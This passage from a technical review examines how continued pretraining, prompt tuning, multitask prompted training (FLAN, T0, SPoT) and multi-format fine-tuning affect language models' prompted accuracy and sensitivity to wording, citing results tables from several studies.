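Including English in the training text made little difference to how well the models predicted Basque. For Llama 2 7B, perplexity was 3.58 without English and 3.35 with it. But without English, the model's accuracy on the puzzles fell almost to zero in the first few training steps and only partly recovered. The puzzles don't require any Basque, so the model had lost some of its ability to infer a task from a prompt. Including English in only the first tenth of training protected Llama 2 about as well as including it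 throughout.

The English text was a random sample of ordinary documents from the Pile, with no added exercises or instructions. General text without question-and-answer material can therefore preserve a model's ability to perform tasks from prompts, which is evidence against a shortage of questions as the main cause of its loss. However, these tests used prompts with solved examples, and a new language is a bigger change than a new subject. Llama 3.1 8B, which already predicted Basque fairly well, lost almost none of this ability.

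Training an instruction-tuned model on raw text can also damage its ability to follow instructions. *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) describes this damage as a known result and proposes presenting the field's text as instructions and responses instead. *ADEPT* (2025) limits how much of the model changes by duplicating selected layers and training only 15% of the parameters. In mathematics and medicine, it beat training the whole model by up to 5.58% on tests of the field and up to 5.76% on general tests.

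### Where raw text still helps

Training on raw text can improve prompted accuracy when the model starts out weak in the field. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models on 7.3 million German medical web pages. With one solved example in the prompt, average accuracy on four German medical exams rose from 49.7% to 56.3% for Mistral-7B and from 59.1% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both gains are more than twice the combined standard error. The third model, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral, started at 71.9% and gained only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

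The two smaller models had more to learn than the English-language models in Jeong and colleagues' study, and web pages are more varied than research abstracts. But training on the web pages still made the models worse at following instructions. Doll and colleagues partly restored this ability by merging each model's weights with those of the original, and average exam scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

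Better prediction of a field's text doesn't guarantee better answers. In *MedLLM* (2026), further training halved a 0.1-billion-parameter model's perplexity on medical text, but its accuracy on four-option medical questions was still only 27.9%. *TELLME* (2026) compares training on plain text with test-style training. In medicine, plain text tended to give lower perplexity, while the test-style method beat the original models by an average of 0.09 points. In finance, the test-style method's average gain was about 9.8%.

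Training on a field's text may also make a model sound like a specialist before it adds to the model's knowledge. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models on German medical text and merged each checkpoint with the original model. An AI judge's preference for the models' written answers reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy reached the same point after a median of 3.5 billion. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On health conversations scored with physicians' criteria, only two of the eight models ended up better than the originals, and those two also had the clearest gains on the exams.

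## Prompt tuning and training on many prompted tasks

In 2021, researchers proposed two ways of using labelled examples to make prompts work better. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and learns a separate prompt for each task. Multitask prompted training puts labelled examples from many tasks into prompt form and trains the model on them, so that it can also respond to prompts for tasks it wasn't trained on.

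Only multitask prompted training improves zero-shot performance. It raised one model from roughly chance level to about 20 points above chance on types of task that were absent from its training. This suggests that much of the apparent inability of base models is a lack of practice with prompts. The trained models still change some of their answers when a question is reworded, and attempts to fix this with further training have had mixed results.

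### Learning a prompt from labelled examples

A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector, called an embedding. The vectors for a written prompt must come from a fixed table with one entry per token. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) instead put extra vectors in front of the input and adjusted their values directly.

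They used T5, a family of models in which one network reads the input and another writes the answer. Let $X$ be the embedded input, with one row per token, and let $P$ be the learned prompt, with $p$ rows. The model receives the two stacked together, $[P; X]$, and the loss for a correct answer $y$ is

$$L(P) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid [P; X],\, y_{<t})$$

This is the usual loss for predicting words. Each training step calculates how the loss changes with each number in $P$ and updates those numbers, while the model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. In the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 100 vectors therefore has 409,600 numbers, about 0.004% of the model's parameter count.

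Prompt tuning isn't a zero-shot method, because its loss includes the correct answer and so it needs labels. Lester and colleagues learned one prompt for each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of English understanding that includes BoolQ, RTE and COPA. Each task had between 250 and about 100,000 labelled training examples.

With the largest T5, the learned prompts averaged 90.5 on SuperGLUE and matched fine-tuning the whole model. With smaller models, they did clearly worse than fine-tuning, but a prompt-tuned T5 with 770 million parameters still beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and used written prompts with solved examples. These scores are probably a little optimistic, since Lester and colleagues decided when to stop training using the same questions they reported scores on.

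The comparison with written prompts is more relevant to the mismatch hypothesis. When Lester and colleagues gave T5 models the written prompts from GPT-3's tests, the models did far worse than GPT-3 models of similar size. Learned prompts are trained on labels, which add information about the task. But the largest T5 also got strong results with a prompt of just one learned vector, and that vector's 4,096 numbers can't hold much of what a model needs to answer questions about a passage. Most of that ability must have been in the fixed model already, and the written prompts didn't bring it out.

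Learned prompts don't resemble pretraining text either. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words closest to each learned vector. The words closest to a single vector were related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the prompt as a whole didn't read as an instruction. No document could contain such a prompt, because its vectors generally don't correspond to any token. So an input can be unlike any text the model has seen and still work very well. Supporters of the mismatch hypothesis could reply that training finds vectors that affect the model in the same way as some familiar text. This is possible but hard to check.

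### Moving a learned prompt to a new domain

Fine-tuning a whole model on one dataset can teach it patterns that hold only in that dataset. A tuned prompt has far fewer trainable parameters for storing such patterns, so Lester and colleagues expected prompt tuning to work better when the subject changed. They trained on SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on six other question-answering datasets without further training. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps the correct one.

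| Test set | Source of passages | Whole model tuned | Prompt tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical papers | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| RACE | School exams | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 |

Prompt tuning gained 2.0 points on average across the six new datasets, but the whole gain came from TextbookQA. On the other five, the average difference was −0.1 points. A prompt trained to spot duplicate questions on the website Quora was 3.2 points more accurate than a fully tuned model at spotting paraphrases in news. When the training task was news paraphrases and the test task was Quora questions, the prompt's accuracy was half a point higher than the fully tuned model's, but its F1 was 1.2 points lower.

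Prompt tuning therefore carries over to new domains about as well as fine-tuning, and occasionally much better. Lester and colleagues call these tests zero-shot, but the models had already been trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same task. The tests measure domain mismatch after the model has learned the task and the answer format.

### T5 and its gap markers

The original T5 models often failed with learned prompts because of their pretraining format. T5's pretraining replaces short stretches of text with numbered markers. In "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", for example, markers might replace "for inviting" and "last". The model then has to write the first marker, "for inviting", the second marker, "last", and a final marker, in that order.

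Every text T5 learned to write therefore began with a marker, and the inputs contained markers too. Fine-tuning can easily stop the model from producing markers. Lester and colleagues suspected that a prompt couldn't, because it doesn't change the part of the model that writes the answer.

"The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning" compares three versions of T5. The first is the original model. The second is the same model with a marker placed before each correct answer, so that the task looks more like pretraining. The third was trained to continue ordinary text for up to 100,000 additional steps, about a tenth as many as in the original pretraining.

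On many tasks, the three middle sizes of the original models never learned to give a permitted answer and scored 0%. They usually copied part of the input or wrote nothing, and repeated runs gave nearly the same results. Adding the marker hardly helped. The extra next-word training improved every size and made prompt tuning work reliably, although the largest model did well without it.

This result is one of the clearest demonstrations of a format mismatch. The extra training added no labels and no new kind of text, and 10% more pretraining can't plausibly explain a rise from 0%. The result also shows that filling a gap in a prompt isn't necessarily a natural task for a model pretrained on gaps, since T5 had only filled gaps in a layout that prompts don't use.

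### What carries over to other tasks and models

Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021), in *SPoT*, tested whether a prompt learned for one task helps with another, which would let developers build a library of prompts. They learned a prompt on one or more source tasks and used it as the starting point for prompt tuning on a new task. The table shows average SuperGLUE scores for T5 Base, which has 220 million parameters.

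| Source of the starting prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None (common words from the vocabulary) | 66.6 |
| GLUE, eight tasks | 73.2 |
| MNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 72.6 |
| SQuAD | 72.0 |
| Five sentiment tasks | 68.6 |
| Continuing ordinary web text (C4) | 67.7 |
| Three translation tasks | 65.3 |
| Six commonsense tasks | 64.0 |
| All of the above kinds and more, 55 labelled sets and C4 | 67.9 |

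Vu and colleagues report a gain of 10.1 points over ordinary prompt tuning, but they trained the baseline for that figure much more briefly. With equal training, the gain is 6.6 points. The gain depends heavily on the source task. Tasks that involve reasoning about sentence pairs helped a lot, while translation and commonsense tasks made the final result slightly worse. Learning a prompt on raw web text added only 1.1 points, which suggests that the useful part of the transferred prompts comes from the labelled tasks.

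Choosing a source by trial and error is slow, so Vu and colleagues also retrieved prompts automatically. They treated an early version of each learned prompt as a description of its task and looked for source tasks with similar prompts. With 16 source tasks and ten target tasks, this let them skip 69% of the sources while keeping 90% of the best possible gain. But describing a new task this way and then tuning on it both require labelled examples from that task, so this form of retrieval doesn't make the method zero-shot either.

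Learned prompts are also tied to their model. Each vector in a prompt has 512 numbers in the smallest T5 and 4,096 in the largest, so a prompt for one doesn't fit the other. Even if two unrelated models use vectors of the same length, nothing in their training makes the same numbers have the same effect in both. Someone who writes a prompt in words can at least try it on any model.

### FLAN and T0

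FLAN and T0, both from 2021, train the whole model on prompted tasks. Researchers take existing labelled datasets, write several templates for each, and fine-tune the model to produce the right answers. To test zero-shot performance, they exclude entire kinds of task from training. T0's training covers tasks such as sentiment, topic classification, summarization and question answering. Its tests include deciding whether one sentence implies another, working out who a pronoun refers to and choosing which sense of a word applies.

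T0 started from the largest T5 after next-word training. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reports that this starting model averaged 43.2% on T0's 11 held-out datasets, where guessing would get 41.7%, and that it averaged 62.5% after the multitask training. So the next-word training that had made learned prompts work reliably was not enough to make written prompts work.

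Since the held-out tasks didn't appear in the multitask training, the model can't have learned their answers there. It could have learned to read an instruction, to pick an answer from a list and to write only that answer. These skills reduce mismatch in both template wording and answer format, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The training may also have improved general skills unrelated to prompts, such as comparing two sentences.

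Wang and colleagues also tested models on a broader collection of about 30 datasets, with prompts that GPT-3's developers had adjusted by hand to suit GPT-3. Most of these prompts present the task as ordinary text for the model to continue instead of explaining it. On the tasks that both collections share, the GPT-3 prompts produced better results than the average T0 prompt with every model, and the advantage was largest for next-word models without multitask training. The mismatch hypothesis predicts this, but prompts tuned for accuracy should outperform prompts that volunteers wrote for variety in any case.

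### The pretraining objective before and after multitask training

FLAN and T0 differ in their starting models as well as their prompts. FLAN started from a left-to-right model trained to predict the next word, whereas most of T0's pretraining consisted of filling in missing text. To find out which approach works better, Wang and colleagues pretrained six models from scratch on the same web corpus, C4, with similar amounts of computation, then gave each one T0's multitask training.

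The table shows average accuracy in percent for versions with 84 billion tokens of pretraining, half the full run. In a "two-way" decoder, each token of the prompt can draw on the whole prompt, not just the tokens before it. An encoder-decoder, like T5, uses separate networks to process the prompt and generate the output. Guessing would score about 33% on the broad tests and 42% on the T0 tests.

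| Model | Pretraining task | Broad tests, before | Broad tests, after | T0 tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right decoder | Next word | 42.4 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Two-way decoder | Continuing a passage | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Continuing a passage | 39.6 | 43.2 | 46.5 |
| Left-to-right decoder | Filling gaps | 37.8 | 45.8 | 48.2 |
| Two-way decoder | Filling gaps | 37.7 | 49.0 | 52.6 |
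| Encoder-decoder | Filling gaps | 34.6 | 49.0 | 56.5 |

The encoder-decoder trained to fill gaps was the worst of the six models before multitask training and the best afterwards. With full pretraining, it led by more on the T0 tests, scoring 60.6% compared with 51.4% for the left-to-right next-word model. The encoder-decoders have about 11 billion parameters and the decoders about 5 billion, but size can't explain the reversal, because the encoder-decoder trained to continue passages is the same size as the one trained to fill gaps and came last after multitask training.

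A base model's zero-shot score can therefore be a very poor guide to what it has learned. Training on 13 billion tokens of prompted tasks raised the model that scored 34.6%, which seems to indicate almost no knowledge, to at least the level of the best of the others. All six models were pretrained on the same corpus, so the subject matter and wording of that text can't explain the differences between them. The format of the prediction task used in pretraining probably explains much of the initial gap.

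Wang and colleagues also tried next-word training between gap-filling and multitask training, as T0's developers had done. In models pretrained on 42 billion tokens, this step raised three of the six scores and lowered the other three, all by about a point or less. A separate step to stop a model from writing markers therefore seems unnecessary when the model is also trained directly on prompts.

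### Using written and learned prompts together

In *Continued Pretraining for Better Zero- and Few-Shot Promptability* (2022), Wu, Logan and colleagues tested whether a model already trained on written prompts is a better starting point for prompt tuning. They took two sizes of T5 that had already had next-word training, trained them on T0's tasks in several ways, and tested them on T0's held-out tasks, either zero-shot or after prompt tuning on 16 labelled examples.

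The experiments tested two kinds of learned prompt. One adds vectors only to the input, as Lester and colleagues did, and the other adds them in every layer of the model. Both keep the written prompt. The table gives the average gain over guessing as a percentage of the guessing score, so a model that gets 60% where guessing would get 50% has a gain of 20%. Each cell shows the result for the model with 770 million parameters first and the one with 3 billion second.

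| Training on T0's tasks | Zero-shot | 16 examples, input vectors | 16 examples, vectors in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.9 / −1.5 | −1.5 / −1.5 | 2.3 / 3.7 |
| Learned prompt only, model fixed | 2.8 / −1.7 | 2.9 / −1.6 | |
| Written prompts, as in T0 | 26.7 / 32.4 | 23.1 / 30.0 | 32.6 / 42.9 |
| Written prompts plus a learned prompt | 30.2 / 33.5 | 30.2 / 33.5 | 37.4 / 43.2 |

For models already trained on written prompts, adding input vectors and tuning them on 16 examples gave worse results than leaving the model unchanged. The smaller model's gain fell from 26.7% to 23.1%, and that of the published 3-billion-parameter T0 model fell from 25.2% to 19.1%. The smaller model still did far better after prompt tuning than a T5 without multitask training (23.1% versus −1.5%). Wu and colleagues suggest that the new vectors disrupt a model that has never seen any, and that 16 examples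 are too few to correct this. Putting vectors in every layer gives training more parameters to adjust, and it improved the results.

The remedy was to include a learned prompt from the start of the multitask training, so that the model learned to work with one. This prompt is the same for all tasks, and the model can use it on a new task without any labels. It raised the smaller model's zero-shot gain from 26.7% to 30.2% and prevented the loss after tuning. The 31% improvement that Wu and colleagues highlight compares the 30.2% with the 23.1%. It comes from avoiding that loss, since tuning the input vectors on 16 examples added nothing.

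The benefit was much smaller in the larger model, where zero-shot gains rose only from 32.4% to 33.5%. When Wu and colleagues then tuned vectors in every layer, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also tried meta-learning, which simulates the later tuning during the multitask training. It did worse than training on all the tasks, perhaps because the simulated tuning left fewer updates for the same amount of data.

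The second row of the table is based on PPT, a method from Yuxian Gu and colleagues that trains a shared prompt and leaves the model fixed. PPT helped in their tests with few labelled examples, but here it stayed close to chance. Wu and colleagues point out that the original tests were easier and that PPT's practice tasks were designed to match them. A learned prompt can apparently carry over to a similar task, but it doesn't replace training the model when the new task is of a different kind.

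### Fine-tuning on one instruction

Developers often fine-tune a model for a single task with a single instruction. The model might then depend on that exact wording, or it might learn the task so well that the wording stops mattering. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) tests this on a search task, where the model decides whether a passage is relevant to a query.

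Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 10,000 labelled pairs of queries and passages with one fixed instruction, then tested them with ten unseen paraphrases of that instruction. The score was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model ranks the top ten passages. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of that score across the ten paraphrases.

| Model | Before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
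|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Fine-tuning reduced sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models, mainly by improving results with bad wordings. For the smallest model with the short instruction, the lowest of the ten scores rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while the highest rose only from 0.48 to 0.55. Presumably the model had learned the task from the labels, so it relied less on the instruction.

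The 8B model was already fairly stable, and neither of its changes was statistically reliable on its own. The difference between the two changes was reliable, though, and had the same direction in all three training runs. The detailed instruction, which defined relevance at length, left the model more sensitive than the short one did. Gemma 2 9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction and Mistral 7B showed none, so the effect may be specific to one model. All of these models had been instruction-tuned before the experiment, and base models might behave differently.

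The scoring method could also change the conclusion. On a product-search task, Choi had the 8B model write "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" and found that sensitivity rose from 0.012 before fine-tuning to 0.014 or 0.017 after. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two words instead, sensitivity was 0.014 before and 0.012 or 0.014 after. Average accuracy was almost the same with both methods, and the fine-tuned model wrote a valid label more than 99% of the time.

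### Practice with several answer formats

Training on different wordings doesn't necessarily help when the form of the answer changes. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took 11,842 multiple-choice questions from tests such as MMLU and had language models rewrite each one as a true-or-false statement, a sentence with a blank and an open question. Each form had three paraphrases, and a model had to get at least two right to count as solving the question in that form.

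The researchers fine-tuned GLM4-9B on a separate set of these questions. In one version, all of the training questions appeared in all four forms. In another, a random 30% appeared in all four forms and the rest only as multiple choice. A control used only multiple choice, with as many training examples as the 30% version. The table gives percentages of the test questions.

| Training | Solved in at least one form | Solved in all four | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank |
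|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 12.1 | 47.7 | 24.8 |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 22.6 |
| 30% in four forms | 90.4 | 17.0 | 51.6 | 28.0 |
| All in four forms | 92.2 | 19.6 | 52.7 | 32.5 |

The control makes this good evidence about the effect of format. More training on multiple choice alone made the model better at multiple choice but did not raise the share of questions it could answer in every form. Training on all four forms raised that share by more than half. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with a share of 6.7% before training, 6.8% after training on multiple choice only and 13.4% after training on all four forms.

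Liu and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the second column by the first, which gives a rise from 15.8% to 21.3%. That ratio is hard to interpret because a model that guessed true or false at random would "solve" half of the questions in at least one form. It is fairer to start with the questions that the model could answer by filling in the blank, where guessing helps little. Before training, the model solved 49% of those questions in all the other forms too. This rose to 60% after training on four forms and 53% after training on multiple choice only. Training therefore improved consistency, but part of the rise in the ratio comes from answering more questions correctly.

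Using a larger model helped more than the training did. GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the questions in all four forms without the training and 31.1% with it. The benefit outside Liu and colleagues' own questions was also small. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, training on four forms raised GLM4-9B's accuracy by 1.2 points on open questions, 0.9 on multiple choice and 0.1 on true or false. Training on multiple choice alone did slightly better on multiple choice and true or false but lowered accuracy on open questions by 1.1 points.

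### When a wording suits one example but not another

In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh examines how far templates can be divided into good and bad ones. The thesis uses the same four base models and design as Sadrieh and Štefánik's study of rewording.

For each test set, Sadrieh measured two gaps. The overall gap is the difference in average score between the best and the worst template. The example gap is the difference between the best and the worst template on a single example, averaged over the examples. The share that comes from the pairing of template and example is then

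$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{overall gap}}{\text{example gap}}$$

With two examples and two templates, one template might get both examples right and the other get both wrong. Both gaps are then 1 and $\rho$ is 0. If each template instead gets a different example right, both templates have 50% accuracy, the overall gap is 0 and $\rho$ is 1.

On average over all models and test sets, 54% of the variability on individual examples disappears when one compares only the averages of the templates. The share was above 70% on most versions of ANLI, which tests inference, and WiC, which tests word senses. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, because a few templates did badly on nearly every example.

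This counts somewhat against the idea that unfamiliar templates are the main problem. A template that the model can't process properly should do badly on most examples, as on HellaSwag. If the same template works for one example and fails for the next, its familiarity alone doesn't determine whether it works, though the combination of template and input could still be more or less familiar.

However, the 54% probably overstates any systematic effect. A model that guessed at random would have a $\rho$ close to 100%, because nearly every example would have some right and some wrong answers while the template averages stayed about equal. ANLI and WiC are hard for small models, so many of their answers may be close to a toss-up, and any slight change could flip them. $\rho$ also rises with the number of templates, and ANLI had 15 while HellaSwag had five.

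Sadrieh then compared ways of training on several templates. The simplest, shuffling all versions of all examples together, gave the best average score in three of the four models. It beat training on a single template by 1.4 to 4.1 points on ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, but didn't reliably make answers to individual examples more consistent.

Putting all versions of an example in the same training step worked less well, although the updates from different templates mostly agreed. Sadrieh found that at least two templates' updates went in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, compared with the 94% expected from five templates with unrelated updates. Averaging them made the update about a fifth smaller.

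Sadrieh's method removes the conflicts by dropping the smallest changes, taking the majority direction for each parameter and averaging only the changes that agree with it. In the two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, this still roughly halved the variance of the score across templates on examples that the model could solve with at least one template. It hardly narrowed the gap between the best and worst templates, and in some cases the variance fell because the model had become consistently wrong. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only small added matrices, the advantage disappeared.

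Two older methods add an auxiliary loss that rewards consistency. One of them, PPCL, penalizes differences between the model's output probabilities for different wordings of the same example. It was the best method for Llama 3.1 8B, but with both Qwen3 models it did worse than training on a single template. In the Llama models, it made the probabilities more alike on the training tasks but not on new tasks.

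The other method, CoIN, pulls together the model's internal vectors for different wordings of an example and pushes apart those for different examples. Sadrieh found that this worked at the end of the correct answer, where CoIN applies its loss, but had a much weaker effect at the end of the prompt, where the model starts answering. Sadrieh then moved the loss to the end of the prompt in the two small models. The vectors there grouped by meaning far more strongly than with any other method, but the answers were no more consistent. ROUGE-L fell by 0.4 points in Llama 3.2 1B and by 4.4 points in Qwen3 0.6B.
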